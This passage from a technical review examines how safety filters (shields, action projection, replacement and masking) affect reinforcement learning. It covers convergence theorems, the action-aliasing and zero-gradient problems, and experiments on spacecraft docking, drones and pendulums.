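In the wall example, a proposal of 3 m/s from 2 m away has the same reward and consequences as a proposal of 2 m/s. Any standard learning algorithm runs unchanged and needs no information about the filter.

### When filtering costs nothing in the long run

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares the filtered process with the problem the engineer wants to solve, which is to find the highest expected return among policies that never fail. It assumes the perfect filter of Hsu and colleagues, which changes a proposal only if the next state could lie outside the largest safe set $\Omega^*$. According to the paper's summary, the filter need only be "sufficiently permissive", but the theorem requires this perfect one.

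Suppose that training starts in $\Omega^*$, that rewards are bounded, and that the dynamics, the rewards and the filter do not change over time. Then:

1. The system stays in $\Omega^*$ throughout training, whatever the learner proposes.
2. An algorithm that provably converges on ordinary decision processes also converges on the filtered one, if the side conditions of its proof still hold there.
3. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the filtered process is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy, as long as it runs through the same filter.

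The third part follows from an equation for the best achievable return $V(x)$, in which a discount factor $\gamma<1$ reduces the weight of later rewards:

$$V(x)=\max_{u}\big\{r(x,\phi(x,u))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(x')]\big\}=\max_{v\ \text{safe}}\big\{r(x,v)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(x')]\big\}.$$

The two maxima are equal because the filter's outputs are exactly the safe actions, and the learner can obtain any of them by proposing it. The right-hand maximum is the one in the equation for the best safe policy. Since $\gamma<1$, that equation has only one bounded solution, so the best return through the filter equals the return of the best safe policy.

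This argument holds whichever safe action the filter substitutes, so replacement and projection with the same safe set have the same optimum. The difference in reward that Krasowski and colleagues measured between them must therefore come from the learning process.

The wall rule is not a perfect filter. If the vehicle can stop instantly and has a top speed of 3 m/s, it can safely drive from 2 m to 0.5 m in 0.5 seconds, but the rule makes it take 1.39 seconds. More training cannot remove this delay. The same proof, with "permitted" in place of "safe", shows that the learner's optimum is the best policy the filter permits. The theorem does not bound how much worse this policy can be than the best safe policy.

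*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a filter that allows for uncertainty in estimated transition probabilities. With few samples, the filter is so cautious that returns suffer, but with more samples, returns approach those of a filter with a fully known model. A filter that relies on the most likely estimates often achieves good returns early on, but it frequently fails to meet the required safety probability.

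Proving convergence also doesn't establish whether a learner needs a hundred thousand steps or a hundred million, and Oh and colleagues leave the rate to future work. The theorem doesn't cover the spread across seeds either. Its second part only carries over existing proofs, such as the one for Q-learning with a table of values, and deep networks generally have no such proof. *RECREG* (2026) extends convergence to Q-learning with a filter that changes during training, but it also requires the learner to visit every state-action pair infinitely often.

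Results on learning speed exist for much simpler systems. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* studies a one-dimensional linear system with unknown dynamics, whose state must stay in a safe region with high probability. The total excess cost of its algorithm, compared with a baseline class of controllers, grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps, so a run 100 times longer cuts the average excess per step to about a tenth. The algorithm is designed specifically for this problem, so the result does not carry over to a standard learner behind a filter.

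### The Safety Gymnasium experiment

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem on a simulated two-wheeled car from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. In the Goal task, the car drives to a fixed point inside a square wall while avoiding four pillars. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside the wall. They trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle, with five seeds per method.

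They used two filters that share a learned fallback controller. The *value-based* filter uses a neural network to estimate whether the situation is safe. The *rollout-based* filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and allows the action if the car nearly stops. For comparison, they trained SAC without a filter, ending the episode at any violation, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the expected number of violations but does not rule them out.

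The rollout-based filter had zero violations in both tasks across all five seeds. That result depends on an accurate forecast, which is much easier to get in a simulator than on a physical car. The value-based filter still had violations because its network's safety estimates were sometimes wrong. Oh and colleagues report the number of these violations only as a curve, which stays below the curves for SAC and CPO in both tasks. They tried several thresholds for this filter and kept the one with the highest return and fewest violations, so the curve shows the best of those results.

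The violation counts leave out the training of the filter itself. The fallback controller took 2 million simulated steps, 20 times the Goal budget. An engineer can train the filter once and reuse it for any task with the same car and failure conditions.

On Goal, both filtered learners reached about the same return as unfiltered SAC. On Circle, the learner with the rollout-based filter reached a higher return than unfiltered SAC, which the theorem does not predict. A policy that never violates a constraint earns the same return with or without the filter, so the best return available to the unfiltered learner is at least as high as the best available to the filtered one. Unfiltered SAC must therefore have settled on a suboptimal policy.

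The rollout-based filter also made learning substantially faster on Circle, but the gain was smaller on Goal. Oh and colleagues suggest that the Circle reward favours high speed near the wall, so the filter prevents many useless crashes, whereas the shortest path to the goal often avoids the obstacles anyway. Episode length could also explain part of the gain. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) notes that filters lead to longer episodes, which helps when rewards are rare. Rewards were frequent in these two tasks, but each crash still ended the unfiltered learner's episode early. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

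The experiment offers no evidence that either filter makes training more stable. Returns varied very little across seeds with either filter, but just as little with unfiltered SAC. They varied much more with CPO, but CPO is a different algorithm, and its networks had 64 units per layer while SAC's had 256.

### Many proposed actions, one applied action

When the vehicle is 2 m from the wall, the filter changes proposals of 2.5 m/s and 5 m/s to 2 m/s, so both lead to the same next state and the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing*. They prove that, for any convex set of permitted actions, projection maps all proposals that lie straight out from a boundary point to that point. With one flat limit, the learner can still distinguish different sideways speeds, but at a corner where two limits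 meet, every proposal in a wedge becomes the same action.

If 2 m/s is the best speed, the aliasing does no harm while the filter is on. Proposals of 2.5 m/s and 5 m/s are then both optimal, and the reward does not favour the one that would be less dangerous without the filter.

The problem arises when the best action lies inside the permitted range. Suppose that the best speed is 1 m/s and that applying a speed $v$ has the value $-(v-1)^2$. Algorithms for continuous actions usually train two networks. The *critic* estimates returns, and the *actor*, which is the policy, changes its proposals to increase the estimated return. At a proposal of 1.8 m/s, the value has a slope of $-1.6$, so the actor lowers its proposed speed. At 5 m/s, the slope would be $-8$ without the filter, but the filtered value is flat, so the actor gets no signal to slow down.

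Random exploration helps only when the policy's mean proposal is near the limit. If proposals have a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, a policy with a mean of 2.5 m/s proposes a permitted speed 16 per cent of the time and can learn that slower is better. With a mean of 5 m/s, this happens about once in a billion proposals. *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that proposals typically break the constraints at the start of training, so aliasing is likely to be worst then.

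### Placing the filter in the environment or in the policy

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways to train a policy with a projection filter. The first treats the filter as part of the environment, as in the filtered decision process. The second makes the projection the last layer of the policy network, so the critic evaluates the applied actions, and the training algorithm differentiates through the projection to update the network.

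Both placements have the same best achievable return. For some algorithms, even the training updates are identical. This is true of advantage actor-critic (A2C), which draws its proposals at random, because its critic rates states without receiving an action and both placements use the probability of the *proposed* action in the policy update.

The placements differ for algorithms with a deterministic policy and a critic that rates actions, such as TD3. With the filter in the environment, the critic has to learn from data that the value is flat beyond the limit. A perfect critic would give the actor no slope there, but an imperfect one may leave enough of a slope for it to recover. With the filter in the policy, the update includes the derivative of the projection. If the first component of the action is speed towards the wall and the second is sideways speed, this derivative is

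$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

whenever the filter intervenes. It removes the first component of every update, however good the critic is. *Escaping from Zero Gradient* (2021) calls this the zero-gradient issue.

Markgraf and colleagues trained both versions on four tasks, with seven training runs per setting. The table gives their average TD3 returns, where values closer to zero are better. For each remedy, it shows the result from the best of four weights.

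| Task | Filter in environment | With reward penalty | Filter in policy | With best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Drone in a vertical plane | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation around obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Building energy management | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

Without remedies, placing the filter in the policy gave worse results on every task except the pendulum. Several runs with this setup never converged, so training varied widely between runs. In these runs, the way the engineers connected the filter to the learner made training less stable.

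When the filter is part of the environment, the usual remedy is a correction penalty on the squared distance between the proposed and applied actions. In the example with a best speed of 1 m/s, a penalty weight of 0.5 gives the flat region a slope of $-3$ at 5 m/s, which is enough to bring the proposal back towards the limit. Because the penalty is part of the reward, the critic's value estimates also include penalties for later corrections, so the policy can learn to avoid states where the filter will soon intervene.

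That does not work for a filter in the policy, because the projection's derivative would still remove the signal. Earlier methods therefore add the squared distance directly to the policy's training loss, which pulls proposed actions back to the edge of the permitted range but no further inside. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that bypasses the derivative by predicting the sum of future penalties from the *proposed* action. This critic did better than the simpler loss on the pendulum, drone and energy tasks, where safe actions are largely also good for the task. The simpler loss did better in navigation, where the best action usually lies on the edge of the permitted range.

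The table somewhat favours the policy version, because the last column gives the best result from two remedies, each tried with four weights. The policy version also took about 4 to 12 times as long to train. All the learners had a filter, so the comparison does not show whether any of them learned more steadily than they would have without one.

Random proposals did not protect A2C from aliasing. On the pendulum, its average return was −177 without a remedy and about −7 with the distance added to the policy loss. Penalties can also make performance worse. In navigation, a reward penalty with weight 2 increased A2C's interventions from 57 to 100 per episode and lowered its return from −19.5 to −56.

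Other methods avoid differentiating through the projection. *Escaping from Zero Gradient* separates the policy update from the projection, while *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* replaces the projection with a learned function that maps the network's output into the permitted set.

### Correcting the policy gradient

Before these comparisons, Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, showed that projection can make a learner choose the wrong action even when its value estimates are right. Let $v$ be the speed towards the wall and $s$ the sideways speed, and suppose that an applied action has the value

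$$Q(v,s)=-(v-3)^2-(v+s-3)^2 .$$

The best action is $(3,0)$. If the filter limits $v$ to 2, it projects this to $(2,0)$, which has a value of $-2$, even though $(2,1)$ is also permitted and has a value of $-1$. Because the nearest permitted action is not always the best one, Gros and colleagues recommend maximising $Q$ over the permitted actions directly. The value estimates for other actions may be meaningless, since the filter never applied those actions and the learner has no data from them.

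This does not contradict the theorem of Oh and colleagues. In the filtered process, the learner assigns the proposal $(3,0)$ the value of the outcome after filtering, $-2$, so it ranks $(2,1)$ higher. The loss arises when a learner ranks actions as if there were no filter and an engineer adds the projection afterwards.

The same mistake can affect policy updates. At the applied action $(2,0)$, the gradient of $Q$ is $(4,2)$. An algorithm that ignores the projection increases both proposed speeds, although a higher $v$ does not change the applied action. Repeated updates push the proposal further past the limit, and because one network controls the vehicle in every state, they can also change the vehicle's behaviour where the filter never intervenes. Gros and colleagues correct the gradient by multiplying it by a matrix $M$, which for flat constraints keeps only the components along the boundary.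 With the matrix shown above as $M$, the corrected gradient is $(0,2)$.

The correction removes the bias but cannot restore the missing information. In the example where 1 m/s is best, the policy proposes 5 m/s and the filter applies 2 m/s. The corrected gradient is accurately zero, because a small change in the proposal would not change the applied speed. The uncorrected gradient uses the slope at 2 m/s, which is $-2$, and would lower the proposal toward 1 m/s. A biased update can work better than an unbiased one when the best action lies inside the permitted range, and worse when it lies on the edge.

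When a policy proposes actions at random, projection concentrates probability on the boundary. If the proposed speeds have a mean of 2.5 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, the filter turns 84 per cent of them into exactly 2 m/s, so the applied action has no ordinary probability density to differentiate. Gros and colleagues prove that the gradient is still unbiased if the algorithm combines the probability of the proposed action with the *advantage* of the applied one, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average. A2C does this automatically when the filter is part of the environment and the training record keeps the proposed action.

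### What an experiment should find

The firmest theoretical prediction is that, by the end of training, the filtered learner should match the best safe policy if the filter is nearly perfect and the algorithm converges. If the learner's return levels off lower, either the filter forbids useful actions or the learner is stuck in a flat region. Researchers can distinguish these cases by running a good hand-designed controller through the same filter. If that controller gets a higher return than the learned policy, the filter's restrictions do not explain the whole shortfall.

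The filter should have little effect on learning if the policy rarely proposes a forbidden action at any stage of training, so a large difference in learning speed between filtered and unfiltered runs would then need another explanation. Two runs with the same seed, one filtered and one not, should be identical up to the first intervention, as long as the filter does not draw from the learner's random number generator.

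Learning through a filter should help most when the reward draws the learner towards the constraint and violations end episodes early, as in the Circle task. Researchers can test this directly by letting the unfiltered learner continue after a violation, which should shrink the filter's advantage.

The filter is most likely to hinder learning when early proposals lie far outside the permitted range and the best action lies well inside it, so the action range that the engineer chooses matters. If the vehicle 2 m from the wall draws its proposals evenly between 3 m/s backwards and 3 m/s forwards, the filter changes 17 per cent of them to 2 m/s. With a range of 20 m/s each way, it changes 45 per cent. An experiment that varies only this range would show how much aliasing slows the learner.

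None of these theorems predicts whether a filter makes results more consistent across seeds. A filter could reduce the spread by preventing unlucky early crashes, or increase it by leaving some runs stuck in a flat region while others escape. Evidence for greater training stability therefore has to come from experiments that compare many seeds with and without the filter.

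## Controlled comparisons of training with and without a filter

An experiment on how a filter affects learning has to train the same algorithm on the same task with and without the filter, over several seeds. It also has to separate the filter's effect from the effect of any penalty. Many filtered learners lose reward whenever the filter intervenes, while the unfiltered learners in the same study lose nothing for unsafe behaviour, so a gain could come from the penalty alone. Hamilton and colleagues published an experiment in July 2022 that tests the filter and the penalty separately. Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark, published in 2022 and revised in 2023, covered more algorithms and more ways of correcting an action, but its unfiltered learners received no penalty.

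### Five ways to train

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 controllers, using ten random seeds for each of 88 set-ups. Besides the pendulum, they used spacecraft docking in two and three dimensions. The spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 m from its target and has to come within 20 m of it at less than 0.2 m/s. Arriving faster counts as a crash. The spacecraft should also obey a speed limit that falls as it approaches the target, but exceeding that limit does not end the episode.

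They compared five training configurations:

1. *Plain baseline*: no filter and no penalty.
2. *Penalised baseline*: no filter, but each step over the speed limit costs 0.1 points plus a tenth of the excess speed in m/s.
3. *Filter alone*.
4. *Filter with a correction penalty* of 0.001 points per intervention.
5. *Filter with corrected action*: the learner's record contains the applied action in place of the proposed one.

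The filters differed in how they judged safety and how they intervened. An *explicit* filter checks the state against a safe set that engineers defined in advance, whereas an *implicit* filter simulates a backup controller to check whether that controller could still keep the system safe. Either type can hand control to the backup (simplex) or project the action. The docking experiments used all four combinations. The pendulum experiments had only an implicit simplex filter and no penalised baseline.

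Each set-up used either proximal policy optimization (PPO) or soft actor-critic (SAC). PPO is *on-policy*, meaning it learns from steps the current policy has just taken, then discards them. SAC is *off-policy*, meaning it stores past steps and reuses them, even if an earlier version of the policy chose the actions. After training, each controller ran 100 episodes with the filter on and 100 with it off.

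### Docking with the filter off

These are the PPO results for two-dimensional docking with the explicit simplex filter. The filter is off in every row, so the figures describe the controllers alone.

| Training | Success | Steps over the limit, per episode | Episode length in steps | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | 0.47 | 132 | 261 | −19.6 |
| Penalised baseline | 0.68 | 1.1 | 759 | 1.7 |
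| Filter alone | 0.83 | 155 | 230 | −18.3 |
| Filter and correction penalty | 0.89 | 1.2 | 703 | 2.1 |
| Filter and corrected action | 0.00 | 18 | 18 | −22.7 |

The filter improved success more than the violation penalty did. But the controllers trained with the filter alone broke the speed limit on two thirds of their steps, compared with half for the plain baseline, so they had learned to dock without learning to obey the limit the filter enforced. Their returns are so low because Hamilton and colleagues applied the safety penalties to every controller at evaluation, including those trained without them. The returns imply that these filter-trained controllers were typically about 0.3 m/s too fast, under a limit that falls from 0.5 m/s at the farthest starting point to 0.24 m/s at the docking zone.

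The gain in docking may come from the narrower range of states that the filtered learner visits. If the filter slows the spacecraft on its approach, more training episodes end in a dock and fewer in a crash, so the learner gets examples of successful docking sooner. An unfiltered learner might gain just as much if some of its episodes started with the spacecraft close to the target and moving slowly. None of the 88 set-ups tested this.

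### Why the penalised baseline won overall

Hamilton and colleagues concluded that the penalised baseline was the most effective configuration, although the filter with a penalty looks best on these figures. They recommended the filter with a penalty only where training itself has to be safe. They ranked configurations by how consistently each produced the best controllers without the filter, and used learning speed to break ties. The other docking results explain their conclusion. This table shows PPO success rates, again with the filter off.

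| Task and filter | Plain baseline | Penalised baseline | Filter alone | Filter and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, explicit simplex | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 2D, explicit projection | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| 2D, implicit simplex | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| 2D, implicit projection | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| 3D, explicit simplex | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| 3D, explicit projection | 0.28 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
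| 3D, implicit simplex | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| 3D, implicit projection | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The penalised baseline did better than the unpenalised one in every row, and averaged about one step per episode over the speed limit in each. Controllers trained with a filter and a penalty did well in most rows and badly in two. Even those that docked reliably often exceeded the speed limit. In two-dimensional docking, the controllers trained with three of the four filters spent about 150 steps per episode over the limit when run without the filter.

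The baseline results also show that the experiment is noisy. Neither baseline used a filter in training or in this evaluation, so each baseline's four results on the same task should differ only by chance. In two-dimensional docking, the penalised baseline ranges from 0.68 to 0.93, although the paper describes a single list of ten seeds. This range is not surprising, because if each trained controller either always docks or never does, and three quarters of them dock, the average of ten seeds has a standard error of 0.14 and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.19. The gap between 0.68 for the penalised baseline and 0.89 for the explicit simplex filter with a penalty is therefore weak evidence that the filter adds anything to a penalty. Excluding three-dimensional docking with implicit projection, where the filter seems to have malfunctioned, the filter with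 a penalty averages 0.81 and the penalised baseline averages 0.80.

In the excluded case, the filter intervened at almost every step. Applying it to the penalised baseline reduced success from 0.80 to 0.03. The three configurations trained with this filter have the same average return under it to four decimal places, because the filter alone determined how the spacecraft moved, whatever the controllers proposed. The controllers therefore had nothing to learn from. This is the extreme form of action aliasing, in which every proposed action leads to the same applied action.

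In the remaining cases, it is harder to attribute the results to the filter or the penalty because the penalties differ in size by a factor of at least 100. A filtered learner loses only 0.2 points in an episode with 200 interventions, compared with the 1 point it gains for docking. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of penalty size to future work.

The other concerns the filter's reliability. With the explicit simplex filter *on*, the controllers trained with that filter alone had an average return of −22.5. Their 242 interventions per episode account for only 0.24 points of the loss, and a failed docking subtracts at most a few more. Most of the rest must come from the deduction for speeding, so the filter apparently let the spacecraft exceed the limit. The paper's reward table lists that deduction for all penalised configurations, which suggests that learners with a filter and a correction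 penalty also incurred it in training whenever the filter let them speed. Part of the apparent benefit of adding a small correction penalty could therefore come from the much larger violation penalty. The violation penalty cannot explain all of the benefit, because the projection filters in two-dimensional docking show the same sign of allowing speeding, and their penalised controllers still sped once the filter was off.

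### Steadier training, and dependence

Hamilton and colleagues' evidence on training stability is in their learning curves, which show the average of ten runs with a 95 per cent confidence interval. They report that the interval was narrower with a penalty than without one, whether or not the learner had a filter. They report no such effect for the filter itself. The plus-or-minus figures in their tables cannot be used to judge the filter's effect on training stability, because they describe the spread over 1,000 evaluation episodes. When each episode is scored as a success or a failure, the success rate determines that spread. For example, a success rate of 0.68 always gives a standard deviation of 0.47, however much the seeds differ.

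Hamilton and colleagues found that controllers trained with a filter sometimes came to depend on it. In two-dimensional docking with the implicit simplex filter, PPO controllers that trained with the filter alone docked in 92 per cent of episodes with the filter on and 34 per cent with it off. Adding the correction penalty changed these figures to 73 and 46 per cent. In three-dimensional docking, controllers trained with the penalty did equally well with the filter on or off. On the pendulum, PPO controllers did worse without the filter only if they had trained on corrected actions. Hamilton and colleagues also noted that some seeds in a set-up became dependent while others did not, and that dependence was more common with PPO than with SAC.

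They also wrote that dependence on a filter can arise only in training with one. But their plain baseline, which trained without the implicit simplex filter, also became less successful when the filter was turned off, dropping from 73 to 27 per cent. The filter makes a careless controller more successful by slowing it down. To show that training with a filter caused dependence, the filtered learner's drop has to exceed that of a controller trained without one. The filtered learner's success fell by 58 percentage points, from 92 to 34 per cent, and the baseline's fell by 47, so the evidence for an effect of training is much weaker than the filtered learner's drop alone suggests.

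Hamilton and colleagues preferred the explicit simplex filter to the others. The projection filters led to successful docking earlier in training, but the simplex filters reached a higher return sooner. Their explanation is that a simplex filter intervenes only at the last moment, so the learner can gather more varied experience, whereas a projection filter steers it away from the boundary early and produces many near-identical samples. This is plausible, but the differences behind the ranking are about as large as the chance differences between repeated baselines.

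Their conclusion that on-policy learning benefits more from a filter has even weaker support. SAC almost never learned to dock, so it had little success to build on. Its best success rate with the filter off was 4 per cent, from a plain baseline. Hamilton and colleagues note that the environment's designers had chosen the reward values with PPO in mind. On the pendulum, SAC had little room to improve because it did well in every configuration. Its only failure in evaluation was one episode out of 1,000, after training with the filter alone.

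### Replacement, projection and masking on a drone

In the drone benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues, controllers had to keep a drone hovering at a fixed point under random disturbances within known bounds. Training lasted 200,000 steps. The replacement filter chose its substitutes at random from the safe actions. The table shows results after training for four of the five algorithms, with the filter on for every filtered learner. Rewards closer to zero are better. The number in brackets is the intervention rate, except for the baseline, where it is the violation rate.

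| Algorithm | No filter | Projection | Projection and penalty | Replacement | Replacement and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 (0.94) | −0.31 (0.47) | −0.33 (0.44) | −0.39 (0.23) | −0.28 (0.10) |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 (0.00) | −0.34 (0.46) | −0.24 (0.02) | −0.13 (0.02) | −0.11 (0.00) |
| TD3 | −0.90 (0.95) | −0.25 (0.26) | −0.22 (0.26) | −0.19 (0.12) | −0.21 (0.13) |
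| SAC | −0.88 (0.96) | −0.20 (0.52) | −0.19 (0.49) | −0.15 (0.05) | −0.15 (0.05) |

The large gains in the table are over the three baselines with continuous actions, which were in violation almost all the time and so had not learned to hover. Any filter that keeps the drone near its target will beat them. The PPO baseline with discrete actions did learn to hover. It had no violations in this evaluation, and its reward of −0.11 equals the best result of any filtered PPO learner. With this algorithm, the filters that projected or masked actions made the final controller worse.

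Comparisons with such poor baselines may also overstate the filter's advantage in training. Krasowski and colleagues treat it as notable that filtered learners with a penalty earned more reward in training than the average baseline, but this would be unremarkable when the baselines are so poor.

The fifth algorithm, deep Q-learning (DQN), chooses from a list of discrete actions, and nearly all of its filtered learners hovered well. Masking gave a reward of −0.16 with TD3, better than replacement or projection, but only −0.43 with continuous PPO. Switching to a fail-safe controller instead of drawing a random safe action lowered the reward for discrete PPO without a penalty from −0.13 to −0.34, but raised it for continuous PPO from −0.39 to −0.27.

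A fixed correction penalty helped PPO most. For discrete PPO with projection, it cut the intervention rate from 46 to 2 per cent and raised the reward. It changed little for SAC and TD3. Both learners in each of these comparisons had the same filter, so the comparisons isolate the effect of the penalty. Comparing a baseline with a learner that had both a filter and a penalty mixes the two effects, because all the baselines learned from the ordinary reward. In the docking experiment, a penalty without a filter was enough to reduce violations to about one per episode. Whether a penalty alone would have been enough for the drone baselines is unknown.

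Krasowski and colleagues report that filtered learners converged at least as fast as the baselines and earned more reward at the start of training. They suggest that a filtered learner has fewer actions to explore, but add that an unfiltered learner may learn more about the dynamics by trying unsafe actions. The higher early reward does not require any learning, since the filter already corrects the worst actions an untrained network proposes. Convergence speed is a poor guide by itself, since TD3 converged faster than any other baseline but its final controllers had a violation rate of 95 per cent.

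The methods differed much less on the pendulum. Except for PPO learners that recorded the projected action as the policy's action, almost every controller ended with a reward between −0.06 and −0.15, with or without a filter. The baselines had no violations after training.

### Which action the learner should record

When the filter changes an action, the training record can pair the outcome with either the action the policy proposed or the action the machine executed. Recording the executed action can ruin learning with PPO, although it seems more accurate because that action produced the outcome.

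PPO assumes that the actions in its record come from its own policy. Suppose that the policy draws a vehicle's speed from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. In its basic form, the update for a recorded speed $u$ changes the mean in proportion to

$$A\,\frac{u-\mu}{\sigma^2},$$

where $A$ is the advantage over the policy's average. Let $\mu=2.5$ m/s and $\sigma=0.5$ m/s. The policy proposes 3 m/s, the filter applies 2 m/s, and the outcome is worse than average because a slower speed would have been better still, so $A=-1$. If the record contains the proposal, the update is $-1\times 0.5/0.25=-2$, and the policy lowers its speed. If it contains the applied action, the update is $-1\times(-0.5)/0.25=+2$. The policy then moves away from 2 m/s in the only direction open to it, towards faster and less safe proposals. PPO limits the size of each update, but that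 does not correct its direction.

Off-policy algorithms such as SAC and TD3 do not have this problem. Their critic learns the value of an action in a given state, which does not depend on whether the policy or the filter chose the action.

In both experiments, PPO trained with corrected actions performed poorly without the filter. In the docking tasks of Hamilton and colleagues, it never docked without the filter, whichever filter it had trained with. After training with the explicit simplex filter in two dimensions, its unfiltered episodes ended after 18 steps on average, and the spacecraft exceeded the speed limit at virtually every step. With the filter back on, the filter intervened at every step. On the pendulum, PPO trained with corrected actions lasted 65 steps without the filter, while other PPO learners stayed upright for all 200. SAC, however, learned the pendulum task well from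 corrected actions.

Krasowski and colleagues found the same split on the drone. These are their results for replacement without a penalty, with the intervention rate in brackets.

| Algorithm | Record contains proposed action | Record contains applied action |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.39 (0.23) | −0.43 (0.86) |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.13 (0.02) | −0.42 (0.82) |
| TD3 | −0.19 (0.12) | −0.18 (0.07) |
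| SAC | −0.15 (0.05) | −0.15 (0.05) |

This is the best-controlled comparison in either paper, because the columns differ only in what is recorded. Krasowski and colleagues recommend recording the applied action only when the algorithm is off-policy, and using a correction penalty where possible. They also tried storing each corrected step twice, once with the applied action and once with the proposed action and its penalty. For PPO with replacement, storing both worked better than storing only the applied action, but worse than storing only the proposed action with its penalty.

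The failed PPO runs also give a rough idea of how much reward the filter supplies by itself. A controller whose proposals are unsafe 86 per cent of the time contributes very little to hovering, but it still earns −0.43, compared with −0.86 for the unfiltered baseline, because random safe actions keep the drone in the safe set. Continuous PPO earned the same −0.43 with masking and −0.39 with ordinary replacement. These learners would have achieved most of their improvement over the baseline without learning anything useful. TD3 and SAC scored well above this level with replacement, so they did learn something while training with the filter. The evaluation does not show how much of that improvement would remain without the filter, since all the filtered learners were tested with it on.

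### What later work changes

Later studies have improved the weakest method in the drone benchmark. The original mask for continuous actions shrinks the whole range symmetrically, which stops a vehicle near a wall from reversing at full speed. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, describe three masks that can follow the true shape of the permitted set. Their *ray mask* measures from the centre $c$ of that set and scales each proposal $a$ along the line from $c$ through $a$:

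$$a_{\text{applied}} = c+\frac{\lambda_{\text{permitted}}(a)}{\lambda_{\text{full}}(a)}\,(a-c),$$

where the two $\lambda$ are the distances from $c$ to the edge of the permitted set and to the edge of the full range in that direction. For the vehicle 2 m from the wall, the full range is −3 to 3 m/s and the permitted range −3 to 2 m/s, so $c=-0.5$. A proposal of 3 m/s becomes 2 m/s, and 1.5 m/s becomes 0.93 m/s, but full reverse stays at 3 m/s. Different proposals always lead to different applied actions, so the learner does not lose information as it does with projection. The standard policy update also remains valid if the record keeps the proposed action.

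Stolz and colleagues trained PPO with these masks on four tasks, including a drone in three dimensions and a simulated walking robot. With each of the three masks, PPO converged faster and reached higher final rewards than it did without a mask. The walking robot's mask represents a limit on the power supply and has nothing to do with safety, so the benefit in that task must come from restricting exploration to useful actions. This supports the view that filters speed up learning by narrowing what the learner explores. The paper describes 50 tuning trials for each masking method and task, and if the unmasked learner did not get as many, some of the gain could come from better settings.

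Penalties have also changed. Hamilton and colleagues and Krasowski and colleagues both deducted a fixed amount for every intervention. According to Markgraf and colleagues, a 2023 study by Markgraf and Althoff found that penalties proportional to the size of the correction often worked better than fixed penalties or none, and a 2025 study by Bejarano and colleagues confirmed this on physical drones. The older experiments may therefore understate what a filter and a well-chosen penalty can achieve together.

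Some recent work still does not separate the effect of the filter from that of its penalty. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trains controllers that also choose how long to wait before the next control update. Longer intervals are better because they reduce communication. Without the filter and its penalty, the average interval fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 on a cart that balances a pole, and from 0.281 to 0.222 on a drone. The paper credits the filter, but its ablation removes both at once, so the penalty could account for some or all of the decrease.

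### How far small tasks generalise

The systems in the two broad comparisons have between two and six state variables. Hamilton and colleagues argue that a trend that holds from the pendulum through to three-dimensional docking will probably hold in more complex environments, but some of their own trends do not hold between two-dimensional and three-dimensional docking. When PPO is trained with the implicit simplex filter and a penalty, its success when tested without the filter rises from 0.46 in two dimensions to 0.92 in three, while with implicit projection it falls from 0.77 to zero. The pendulum is a particularly poor guide to long tasks because the published settings give its PPO learner a discount factor of zero, so it was trained to maximize only the reward for the current step.

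Krasowski and colleagues argue that results from small systems should transfer to complex machines, because engineers often check a complex machine's safety with a simplified model of a few variables and treat everything the model leaves out as a disturbance. This is a reasonable argument about the filter, which may work with six variables on a much larger machine. But the learner still has to control the whole machine, with more joints, more sensor readings and more ways to fail, so exploration becomes harder. Krasowski and colleagues also call for tests on more complex benchmarks before anyone ranks the three methods.

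The finding that recording corrected actions harms training with PPO should transfer better than the ranking of filter types. The harm follows from how PPO works, and both laboratories observed it on every task they tried. The ranking has weaker support. Hamilton and colleagues base their preference for an explicit simplex filter on a handful of runs per set-up, and Krasowski and colleagues prefer replacement but favour masking when the algorithm is TD3.

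## Experiments that remove the filter after training

A controller trained with a safety filter can appear competent even when it relies heavily on the filter. Switching the filter off after training shows how the controller behaves alone. If it then succeeds less often, that does not prove that training with the filter caused the drop. In Hamilton and colleagues' spacecraft docking experiments, the baseline trained without the filter also succeeded less often when the filter was off.

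### Crossing training with run time

To separate the causes, researchers need to train one controller with the filter and one without, then test each with the filter on and off. Let $Y_{ab}$ be a result such as the success rate, where $a$ is 1 if the controller was trained with the filter and $b$ is 1 if the filter is on during the test.

- $Y_{10}-Y_{00}$ compares the two controllers with the filter off. It measures how training through the filter changed the controller itself.
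- $Y_{11}-Y_{01}$ compares them with the filter on. An engineer who plans to keep the filter needs this figure to decide whether to train through it or add it afterwards.
- $Y_{01}-Y_{00}$ measures what the filter does at run time for a controller that has never met it.

Training has caused dependence if the filter-trained controller loses more than the other one when the filter goes:

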